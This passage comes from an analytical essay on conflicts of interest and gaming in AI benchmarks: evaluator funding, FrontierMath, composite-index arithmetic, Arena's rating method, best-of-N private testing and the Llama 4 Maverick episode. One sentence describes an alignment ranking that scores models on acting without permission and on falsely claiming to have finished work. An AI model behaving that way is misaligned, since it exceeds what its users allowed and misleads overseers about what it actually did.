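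Arena's free testing has the same use. Labs can test unreleased models on the site under anonymous names, and Arena's published rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, provide for sharing conversations from those tests with the labs "to help them improve their models". Arena does not mention fees in the rules, so it's unclear where the free testing ends and the paid service begins.

Data vendors have added model rankings to their business of selling training data. Scale AI co-wrote Humanity's Last Exam and runs several leaderboards. In September 2025 it added one based on votes from contributors in more than 100 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). The contributors are unpaid, but they get free use of models that would otherwise cost hundreds of dollars a month. Mercor publishes APEX, a test of professional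 work in fields such as law, medicine and investment banking. Surge AI also publishes leaderboards.

Suppose a vendor hires 100 lawyers to write 5,000 tasks, each with a marking scheme. It publishes 200 as a benchmark and sells the rest to a lab. The lab never sees the 200 test tasks, so there is no contamination. But its model was trained on tasks written by the same lawyers, in the same format and marked the same way, so it will probably score higher on the benchmark than an equally capable model whose maker bought its data elsewhere. The vendor can then advertise the higher score as proof that its data works.

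A vendor that sells training data may also gain from low scores. If every model fails its new test of legal work, labs have a reason to buy legal training data, which the vendor sells. This gives it a motive to write tests that models fail but that its own data can help them pass. An evaluator that depends on launch-day publicity has more to gain from high scores.

This conflict is larger than Arena's because more money is involved. The Next Web reported that Mercor's annualized revenue had passed $1 billion in 2026, ten times Arena's, and that Handshake, another company in this market, was close to that figure. For a vendor of that size, a benchmark may be worth more as advertising than it could earn from selling the results.

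Scale AI's experience suggests that labs care about such conflicts when a rival benefits. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive. According to press reports soon afterwards, Google and OpenAI were cutting back their work with the company. They were reportedly worried that Meta might learn what its competitors were training on, so this isn't evidence about test scores, but it does show that a supplier can lose some of its largest customers by appearing to take sides.

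### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A lab can also pay for the test itself, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. It commissioned 300 problems from Epoch AI, which recruited mathematicians to write them. In a January 2025 clarification, Epoch AI said that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to the questions and solutions, except for 50 problems that Epoch AI was setting aside as a held-out test set. OpenAI would get only the questions for those.

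Hardly anyone outside OpenAI and Epoch AI knew that OpenAI was supporting FrontierMath when Epoch AI published the benchmark in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI presented o3 with a FrontierMath score of 25.2% (some accounts give 25.3%), and on the same day Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper. Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director of Epoch AI, called the lack of transparency a mistake in January, after complaints that the contributing mathematicians hadn't known who was paying. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

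Epoch AI defended the score by citing the held-out set and OpenAI's verbal promise not to train on the rest of the problems. Both gave little assurance in December. The held-out set wasn't finished, and Epoch AI had not run o3 itself, so the only source for the 25.2% was OpenAI, which also owned the test.

The known facts don't establish that OpenAI cheated, although ZDNet Korea's *AI 평가의 역설* ("The paradox of AI evaluation"), an article about a paper by Sam Hind of the University of Manchester, calls its double role as sponsor and test-taker obvious cheating. If OpenAI had trained o3 on the solutions it held, we would expect a score well above 25%, because the model could have memorised most of the answers. But the score alone can't rule out subtler advantages, such as using the problems to decide which version of o3 to develop further.

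When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got a score of about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have reached its higher score with a better harness or more computing power, and noted that OpenAI had tested on an earlier set of 180 problems while Epoch AI had used a later set of 290. The released o3 was also a different version from the one OpenAI had shown in December, which had earned the famous score but was not available to customers. The gap is therefore weak evidence of cheating.

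OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath's hardest tier, which came out in July 2025. This time Epoch AI gave OpenAI access to 28 of the 48 private problems and held back the other 20. In January 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 10 of the 20 held-out problems (50%) and 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see (18%). If access had raised the score, we would expect a higher rate on the problems OpenAI could see. The comparison is a direct check for that effect and shows no sign of it, though the numbers are small and the two groups may differ in difficulty. Epoch AI could make the comparison only because it had withheld some problems from OpenAI.

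### The comparison with credit ratings

Credit rating agencies have had a similar conflict of interest for half a century. Companies that sell bonds pay an agency, such as Moody's or S&P, to rate the risk that they won't repay, and investors rely on that rating. After 2007, when many highly rated mortgage securities collapsed, critics blamed this arrangement for some of the inflated ratings.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) presents a formal model of rating inflation. An agency studies a bond and privately gets a good or bad signal about it. It then offers the company a rating, and the company pays the fee only if it accepts and publishes that rating. An agency with a bad signal can be honest and earn nothing, or offer a good rating and collect the fee. If it inflates the rating and the bond later defaults, its reputation suffers.

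A rating agency is tempted to inflate a bond's rating when the fee exceeds the expected cost to its reputation. That cost is the probability that the agency's signal is right, times the probability that a bad bond defaults, times the value of the reputation the agency would lose. If the signal is right 90% of the time, a bad bond has a 20% chance of default and the reputational loss is $10 million, the expected cost is $1.8 million. The agency would then inflate the rating for a $2 million fee but not for a $1 million one. In a boom, the chance of default might fall to 5%, which would reduce the expected cost to $450,000, and either fee would be enough.

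Two other parts of the model matter for AI. Some investors take ratings at face value, and the more of them there are, the more a good rating is worth to the company. Competition between agencies can also make things worse, because a company that gets a bad rating from one can go to another and publish only the good one. The paper recommends that agencies collect their fees before proposing a rating and disclose every rating they produce.

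Labs can shop for ratings in much the same way, as OpenAI may have done when it moved the Intelligence Index from near the top of one launch page to the bottom of the next. With several evaluators and dozens of benchmarks to choose from, a lab can nearly always find one on which it leads, even if every evaluator is honest. Readers who don't look beyond the launch page are in the same position as the trusting investors.

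The fee works differently, however, because the agency in the model gets paid only for a rating the company likes. Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions, and Sacra writes that Arena's revenue depends on how many votes and prompts a customer uses. On these terms, an evaluator earns the same whether the AI model does well or badly, which is close to the upfront payment that Bolton and his colleagues recommend. A disappointed lab can still decline to buy again, so the evaluator's income still depends on results, but more slowly and weakly.

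Labs also have less power to suppress a bad result. Under its rules, Arena can't stop testing a public model once it has started, and it will publish the score. Artificial Analysis ranks public models whether or not their makers are customers. But labs get the results for unreleased models privately.

However, evaluators run less risk of exposure than credit rating agencies. A default publicly proves a good rating wrong, or at least makes it embarrassing. No comparable event exposes a model's inflated score. Its users may be disappointed, but they rarely know what score it deserved, and a few months later they have moved on to its successor. In terms of the model, p is small, so even an evaluator with a valuable reputation has less to fear than the size of ρ would suggest. Inflated scores are easier to expose on benchmarks with published questions, because anyone can rerun them.

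### Has payment changed any scores?

Evaluators answer that they sell neutrality. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that there is "no use doing what we do unless it's independent". When LMArena began charging, it promised to evaluate all models by the same method, "with no preferential treatment", and said that its ranking of public models would not depend on any commercial interest. Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones* reported that Arena, when it raised its latest round, said the world needs a neutral third party to measure how safe AI is in the hands of real people. The argument is self-serving but has merit, because much of Arena's $3.1 billion valuation presumably rests on public trust in its rankings, and no single lab's fees would make up for losing that trust.

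Hill-Smith also said that labs watch one another. Artificial Analysis tells them that it will retest their models through anonymous accounts, and none has objected. He said this is because each lab wants to be sure that its rivals can't rig the results. Rankings make this kind of policing more likely than bond ratings do, because a lab that moves up a ranking pushes another down, while one company's good bond rating does its competitors little harm.

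The best-known criticism of Arena came in 2025, when researchers from Cohere Labs, Princeton and MIT accused it of giving large companies advantages in private testing and in access to user data, as The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* describes. Cohere Labs belongs to Cohere, which sells competing language models and has an interest in the outcome. LMArena disputed the claims. The large labs couldn't have bought any advantages the study found through LMArena's paid evaluations, although the study is sometimes taken as evidence that paying customers get better scores. Its data ran from January 2024 to April 2025, and LMArena didn't start selling evaluations until September 2025.

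Labs' suspicion of each other is a good defence against an evaluator favouring one lab, but a weak one against it favouring all its big customers at once. OpenAI would presumably object if Arena bent a rule for Google, but it has much less reason to object to a rule that helps both of them at the expense of a university group or a small company. The small company may not have the staff to analyse two million votes.

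The rankings are weak evidence for or against bias. SiliconANGLE reported that in January 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Arena's list, followed by xAI's Grok 4.1. Google and xAI were customers, as was OpenAI, but these companies make a large share of the strongest models, so customers would hold many of the top places on an unbiased list too. The alignment ranking that Arena launched in October, which scores models on faults such as acting without permission or claiming to have finished work they haven't, is also weak evidence. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reported that several OpenAI models led the preliminary list, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Arena has named OpenAI as a customer and has not named Anthropic in the same announcements. The order could reflect bias, or a careful evaluator could have found OpenAI's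 models better behaved.

A better test would compare scores before and after an evaluator starts charging the companies it evaluates. Jiang, Stanford and Xie did this for bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). Moody's began charging issuers in the early 1970s, while S&P went on charging investors until 1974. During the overlap, Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average than S&P did. After S&P switched, its ratings rose for the bonds with the greatest conflict of interest, those with high expected fees or lower credit quality.

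Arena's switch in September 2025 allows a similar comparison. Researchers could use models ranked by both Arena and Artificial Analysis to check whether, after that date, Arena's customers gained more on other labs in Arena's rankings than on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The comparison would be messier than the bond study because the two evaluators measure different things and Artificial Analysis also sells to labs. Researchers would also need to know when each lab became a customer, but Arena's announcements name only some customers and give no dates for them.

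## How a composite score is calculated and what it rewards

Anyone who uses the Intelligence Index to pick a model, or to check another ranking for bias, depends on how Artificial Analysis combines its tests. The company publishes the tests, their weights and the scaling rules, so a lab can work out in advance how much an improvement on each test would add to its score.

### Nine tests in one weighted sum

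On its methodology page, Artificial Analysis describes version 5.0.1 of the index, which it introduced in November 2026. It has nine tests in four categories (Knowledge Work, Coding, Science and General), and each category makes up 25% of the total. The formula is a weighted sum:

Index = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀)

Each s is a model's score on one test, from 0 to 1, and each w is that test's weight. The weights add up to 1, so a model that scored 60% on everything would have an index of 60. The sum has ten terms because AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge, counts twice, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for not making answers up. A model that declined to answer any of the 3,000 questions would get all 5 points for not making answers up and none of the 10 for accuracy.

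| Test | What the model does | Weight | Tasks | Attempts per task | Index points for one more task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Long office projects | 15% | 91 | 1 | Uses Elo |
| AutomationBench-AA | Work across several business apps | 5% | 657 | 1 | 0.008 |
| GDP.pdf | Questions on long documents | 5% | 100 | 5 | 0.05 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | 132 | 3 | 0.11 |
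| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work by typed commands | 10% | 66 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research by typed commands | 15% | 70 | 3 | 0.21 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% | 40 | 5 | 0.25 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions | 15% | 3,000 | 1 | 0.003 (accuracy) |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert exam questions | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 |

The last column is the test's weight divided by its number of tasks, assuming the model gets full marks on the extra task in every attempt.

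AA-Briefcase uses an Elo rating instead of a percentage score. Language models compare pairs of submissions and check each one against a marking scheme, and Artificial Analysis calculates the rating from the results. It then converts the rating to a score with the formula clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000), where "clamp" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the test in October with 1,812 Elo points, which converts to 0.656 and contributes 9.8 of a possible 15 index points.

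The index keeps this rating as it was when Artificial Analysis added the model, even though ratings on the company's website can change later as new models join the comparisons.

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher who keeps an online gallery of model designs, lists the category scores of Mistral Large 4 as 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7. Their average is 26.05, which is consistent with the official total of 26.0 that he gives (Raschka, 2026). He warns that the average and the official total can differ for other models because of the frozen ratings.

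### What one more task is worth

Each task adds the most to the index when its test is small and has a large weight. Solving one more CritPt problem adds 0.25 index points, as much as answering 25 more HLE-Diamond questions correctly or completing 33 more AutomationBench-AA tasks. On AA-Briefcase, gaining 100 Elo points adds 0.75 index points. On the standard Elo scale, a model with a 100-point advantage would win about 64% of its comparisons.

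When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5.0 on 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57, GPT-6.1 Sol with 55 and Gemini 4 Argon with 50. OpenAI could have made up a one-point gap with any one of these improvements to Astra:

- four more CritPt problems
- five more Terminal-Bench-Science tasks
- seven more Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks
- nine more FrontierCode tasks
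- 100 more HLE-Diamond questions
- 133 more Elo points on AA-Briefcase

The arithmetic doesn't account for how hard the four physics problems are to solve. CritPt has 70 problems, and the hard subset leaves out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. The problems Astra still fails may need a real advance in physics reasoning. Artificial Analysis also keeps the list of problems in the subset private, so a lab can't simply practise on the right four. Still, a lab choosing between two projects of similar difficulty can see which one adds more to its score.

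Opus 5.5 could raise its index score most by improving on FrontierCode. It scored 46% there, so a perfect score would add 8.1 points, compared with 3.9 points for a perfect score on CritPt, where it scored 61%.

It is hard to know whether a one-point lead means anything. In the text of its version 5 announcement, Artificial Analysis gave the totals as whole numbers with no margin of error, so totals reported as 58 and 57 could be almost equal or almost two points apart. The task counts allow a rough estimate of the noise. Opus 5.5 scored 59% across 210 attempts on Terminal-Bench-Science. If each attempt had an independent 59% chance of success, the score would typically vary by 3.4 percentage points between full runs, or 0.5 points on the index.

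The same calculation for Opus 5.5's scores on Terminal-Bench-Science, CritPt, FrontierCode and HLE-Diamond, which together make up half the index, gives a typical variation of about 0.7 points. Two equally good models would typically differ by about one point through chance alone. This overstates the noise in these four tests, because a real model reliably solves some tasks and reliably fails others, but the other half of the index adds more noise. We can therefore treat Opus 5.5 and Astra as roughly level, but an eight-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon is far too large to be due to chance.

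### What the scoring favours

Much of the index gives no credit for nearly finishing. On both Terminal-Bench tests, a task passes only if every automated check passes. On AutomationBench-AA, a model that breaks one rule, such as changing a record it should have left alone, scores zero on that task. On FrontierCode, a software change scores zero if it fails any essential check.

GDP.pdf, a test written by the data company Surge AI, has 100 tasks with 1,275 marking criteria, or about 13 each. A task counts only if the model meets all of its criteria. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 34% of the tasks, close to October's best score of 33%. Raising that rate to 95% would let it pass about 51% of the tasks and add nearly 0.9 points to its index. Small gains in reliability can therefore raise the score a lot, while a model that meets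 half the criteria on every task passes none.

Language models do much of the grading, and some come from labs whose models are being ranked. An OpenAI model is the judge on FrontierCode, GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, which together have 45% of the weight. AA-Briefcase uses panels of three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which Artificial Analysis says reduces bias toward a judge's own model family. Bias is least likely where the judge only compares a short answer with the answer key. It could matter more on AA-Briefcase, where judges decide which of two reports has the better analysis and looks more professional.

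Changing the graders can also change the composite score. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judges on three tests and updated a fourth. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, more than the one-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Astra in October.

The formula also leaves out cost. Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest reasoning setting and 58 at its highest, while the average cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. GPT-6.1 Sol came within four points of the higher score at about an eighth of the cost. Artificial Analysis reports these costs next to the index, but a lab that cares only about its rank still has an incentive to offer a slow and expensive top setting.

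A lab gets little or no credit for improvements outside the nine tests. The tests are in English and mostly text, and Artificial Analysis measures speech, visual reasoning and 16 languages separately. A lab that greatly improved its model's Swahili would gain nothing on the index. Image input still helps, because 272 of the 1,000 HLE-Diamond questions include a picture, and models are graded on all of them even if they can't read images.

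### Nine versions in eleven months

In January 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index. The new version removed three tests that, according to VentureBeat, AI companies had long cited in their marketing. Four of its ten tests have since been replaced by direct successors, and the other six have been dropped.

| Version | Date (2026) | Added or upgraded | Removed |
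|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 |
| 4.1 | June | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom |
| 4.2 | September | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond |
| 4.3 | September | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking |
| 5.0 | October | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt hard subset, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam |

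Versions 4.1.1, 4.3.1, 4.3.2 and 5.0.1 mainly changed judges, grading or the way Artificial Analysis fits Elo ratings.

Saturation explains only some of the removals. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because they no longer separated the best models. But the Substack author datamager fitted a statistical model to the company's results and forecast that SciCode, a scientific programming test, and τ³-Banking, a customer service test, would remain useful past 2028. Artificial Analysis had removed both by the end of October 2026. The company said it also wanted more realistic work and more private tests, which now make up 60% of the weight.

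Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 of its Index on 4 September, the day after GPT-6 Astra's launch, and wrote that it had "deliberately held back updates to keep the Index stable through recent major model launches". Holding back updates gives labs a steady target while they prepare a release.

The next table shows how models' scores changed with each version. The version 3.0 figures come from the news site Aigazine. The version 4.0 figures come from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* and from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), which recorded the ranking on 7 June. Three figures in the next column come from OpenAI's launch pages, and the rest of the table comes from Artificial Analysis.

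| Model | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 or 4.1.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 50 | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 48 | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 61.4 | 56 | | |
| GPT-5.5 | | 60.2 | 55 | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | | 57.2 | 46 | | |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | | 53.8 | 42 | 26 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 58.9 | 47 | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | | 65.7 | 53 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 61.2 | 53 | 57 |

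GPT-5.2's score fell by almost a third in January, although the model had not gotten worse. This agrees with datamager, who replayed four versions of the index from archived pages and found that a version change had moved published scores by about 30% on average and by up to 50%. The author has not yet released the code.

Models lost different amounts, which changed both the gaps between them and their ranking. In June, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost about five points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost eleven. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro was 2.3 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro on version 4.0 and two points behind it on version 4.1.

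The September changes helped Astra. On launch day it was 4.5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1, but on version 4.3 the two were tied at 53. Artificial Analysis had added GDP.pdf and Terminal-Bench 4.0, each with a weight of 10%, and Astra led Fable 5.1 by about seven percentage points on both, which was worth 1.4 index points. The company had also cut the weight of GDPval-AA, its version of OpenAI's office tasks, from 20% to 10%. Press coverage of the launch suggests that Astra did worse on that test than its predecessor. Nothing suggests that Artificial Analysis made the changes to help OpenAI, but its choice of weights was enough to erase Anthropic's lead.

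In October, Astra's score rose from 53 to 57, while the score of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.AI, fell from at least 42 to 32. The new tests may require abilities that GLM-5.3 lacks, or the old ones may have overstated its abilities, but we can't tell which from the totals alone.

A test can also become harder, with no change in the models, when only its harder problems are counted. Opus 5.5 scored 61% on the 40 hard CritPt problems. If it also solved the 30 easier ones every time, its score on all 70 would be 78%, so counting only the hard problems would lower its index score by 1.7 points. If Astra also solved all 30, counting only the hard problems would widen its CritPt lead over Opus 5.5 from about 0.6 index points to 1.1.

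Comparing scores from different versions of the index can therefore mislead readers about whether models have improved. In November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65. Fable 5.1 had scored 65.7 in early September, so someone who didn't know the index had changed would conclude that Anthropic's model had become slightly worse.

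Users also can't always look up an older model's score on the new version. When Raschka updated his gallery in early November, 87 of its models had pages on the Artificial Analysis site, but only 15 had a version 5.0 total. That month, the Globaia dashboard switched to Epoch AI's index because version 5 covered only the newest models.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no fixed weights. Epoch AI estimates how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time, with a method related to the one that keeps scores on school admission tests comparable when the questions change. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set it out in one equation:

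score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope α determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes difficulty.

Suppose there are two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0. Model B scores 88% on it, so its capability is 2. B also scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2. Model C has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 73%, which puts its capability one unit above the difficulty, at 3. We can now compare A with C, even though they share no benchmark, and predict that C would score about 95% on the easy one.

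Real scores never fit the model exactly, so the software starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores for the 6,802 possible pairings of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The method ignores the missing four-fifths rather than counting them as zeros. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 in the published index.

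A hard new benchmark doesn't lower every model's score, because the low results raise the estimate of its difficulty instead. Old and new models therefore stay on one scale, although earlier values can shift slightly as Epoch AI refits the index to new results. Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index with version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index. The Progress Index also estimates ability statistically and, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), draws on Epoch AI's method. The Intelligence Index remains the company's main measure of the newest models.

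The Epoch index would be harder for a lab to target in some ways. It has no published number of points per task, and the value of a better result depends on how other models did on the same benchmark. It also uses more benchmarks. If a model scores 50% on four equally hard benchmarks with a slope of 1, raising one score to 60% would raise its estimated capability by about 0.1 units. That is roughly ten weeks of progress at the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues measured for the best models. With 20 such benchmarks, the same improvement would be worth about two weeks.

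Benchmark scores near 100% do little to show which model is better. But on the Intelligence Index, a gain of five percentage points on a test adds the same amount to the composite score whether the model starts at 40% or 90%.

But labs can exploit missing scores in a way they can't with the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis runs its nine tests itself, while Epoch AI takes some of its scores from labs' own reports and needs only four benchmarks to rate a model. Suppose a model does 0.4 units better than its overall level on four benchmarks and correspondingly worse on six others. If the lab reported all ten, the estimate would be accurate. If it reported only the best four, and nobody else tested the model, the estimate would be 0.4 units too high, or almost nine months of progress. Epoch AI acknowledges that labs might cherry-pick in this way, and limits the effect by running its own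 tests and including results from independent leaderboards, whether good or bad.

It also acknowledges that labs can optimise for particular benchmarks and says there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do so more aggressively. The statistics cannot correct for inflated scores on many benchmarks at once, because a model whose scores are all too high looks the same as a more capable model.

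*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a similar statistical model to estimate how fast the price of AI falls after adjusting for quality. Excluding benchmarks flagged for contamination affected the distances between models much more than their order. The ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the estimated price decline changed by 0.49 log points a year, a large amount compared with the main estimate of 0.73 (about 52% a year).

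The single scale also hides differences between labs. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests image understanding, while Gemini models did the opposite. They call this weak evidence that the two labs optimise for different things. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, paid for the research, and two of the five authors work there. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* described the index itself as an independent product.

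Epoch AI publishes a margin of error for each model. In its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. That range is about a third as wide as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so the index is better suited to measuring progress over a year or two than to deciding which of two new models is ahead.

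## Private testing and publishing only the best result

A lab can look better on Epoch AI's index by reporting only the benchmarks on which its model did best. It can also look better on Arena, where labs privately test several versions of an unreleased model and can then release the one voters liked most.

### From votes to ratings

Arena shows visitors answers from two unnamed models. They vote for one answer or a tie, and see the models' names only after voting. They can also compare named models, but according to Arena's *FAQ* those votes don't count toward the ranking.

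Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking things that people compare in pairs. Each AI model gets a rating R, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Software searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose model A beats model B in 640 of 1,000 votes, and B beats model C by the same margin. A's rating is then about 100 points above B's, and B's is about 100 points above C's. A and C have never been compared directly, but the 200-point gap implies that A would win about 76% of the votes between them.

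The site originally used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts ratings after each game. LMSYS, the university research group that then ran the site, updated the system in December 2023 and described the change in *Chatbot Arena* (2023). The newer method can also account for other features of an answer. Arena uses this for "style control", which adjusts for features such as length that attract votes without making an answer better.

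A rating is estimated from a limited number of votes, so it contains noise. After 2,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's rating will typically be off by about 8 points. The leading models are rated close together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that in early 2026 the top model on Arena would have beaten the 20th in only 58% of votes. That is a gap of about 56 points, or an average of three points per place, so 8 points of noise can move a model two or three places.

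### Why labs test unreleased versions

Near the end of development, a lab usually has several candidate versions of a model, each trained slightly differently. None is best at everything, so thousands of votes from strangers are useful for choosing between them. Private testing also gives the lab conversations to learn from and can provide a rating in time for launch day.

In March 2024, LMSYS published rules for private tests of unreleased models (LMSYS, 2024). Under these rules, it added a lab's model to the site under an anonymous label and kept it there until the rating settled or the lab withdrew it. LMSYS then sent the lab the rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes, and removed the model. Private tests became common, and in *Celebrating Community Impact*, a post marking three million votes, LMArena counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

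### The arithmetic of choosing the best

Best-of-N selection means testing N versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Suppose all N versions are equally good, and each measured rating contains random noise with a standard deviation of s. The ratings will differ only because of noise, and the lab publishes the highest. With 2 versions, the highest rating is on average 0.56s above the true one. With 10 versions it is about 1.5s above, with 27 about 2s, and with 50 about 2.2s. If s is 8 points, the best of 10 versions will look about 12 points better than it is, and the best of 27 about 16 points better.

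Real versions differ in quality, so part of the lead is genuine. If the versions' true ratings have a standard deviation of t, their measured ratings have a standard deviation of √(s² + t²). The best of 27 leads the average version by about twice that standard deviation, and on average a share t² / (s² + t²) of the lead is real. The table shows the split when s is 8 points.

| Spread of true ratings (t) | Lead of the best version over the average | Real part | Luck |
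|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 20.0 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 15 | 34.0 | 26.5 | 7.5 |

So the more the versions differ, the more a lab gains from testing many of them, and the less of the gain is luck.

New votes can remove the part of the released version's lead that came from luck. If Arena discarded the votes from private testing and started again after release, the version's rating would on average be correct. If it kept 2,000 old votes and added 2,000 new ones, about half the luck would remain. Any real lead would remain either way, but it would only mean that Arena's visitors prefer that version, possibly for reasons that matter little to other users.

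### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models, in April 2025. An "experimental" version of one of them, Maverick, ranked second on the Arena leaderboard behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many users assumed Meta had released this version, then noticed that the public one lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the answers on Arena.

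The ranked model was called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. Meta acknowledged in fine print that it was an "experimental chat version" it had "optimized for conversationality", according to a Verge report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants". LMArena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out.

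Two days after the release, LMArena wrote that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to change its rules (statement reprinted in Willison, 2025). It also added the public version of Maverick to the leaderboard, where that version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

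Such a large drop can't be noise. The experimental version was better at winning votes, so collecting more votes on it would have confirmed its high rating. Only a test of the downloadable model showed the problem.

In a January 2026 interview, Yann LeCun described Llama 4 results as "fudged" and said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Branford and Kraft treat the "fudged" remark as an admission of manipulation. His claim about different models fits Maverick, since Meta used a chat version for Arena, which tests chat. That substitution had been public for nine months, so his remark adds little about Arena. It matters more as testimony that the same thing happened on other tests, although he didn't name them in the passage Branford and Kraft quote.

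### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), published at the end of April 2025 by Cohere and university researchers, accused Arena of favouring large companies. The researchers say, in an account quoted in Willison's *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), that they started the study after noticing that Cohere's open-weight model Aya Expanse appeared in fewer battles than proprietary models. When they asked the organisers about this, they learned that some labs were testing several versions in private.

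Singh and colleagues used records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. These records didn't include private tests, so the researchers also collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked both models in each battle who had made them. This was unlikely to affect the ranking, because Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity. As a precaution, the researchers also voted only for ties.

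"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributes 27 privately tested model versions to Meta in the weeks before Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for image understanding, for a total of 43. Reka, a small company, had one, and no university lab had any. These attributions are approximate because a model can misidentify its developer, and Meta's number is probably unusually high because the researchers collected data just before the Llama 4 launch. The abstract of the version for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, no longer names Meta and says that one provider tested 27 versions before releasing one that ranked second.

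Rankings from 2024 also provide indirect evidence of private testing. A Gemini model took first place on 14 November, a new version of ChatGPT replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model took first place a day later. Google is unlikely to have built a new model within a week, so it had probably been testing several versions in parallel.

#### Simulations and a live test

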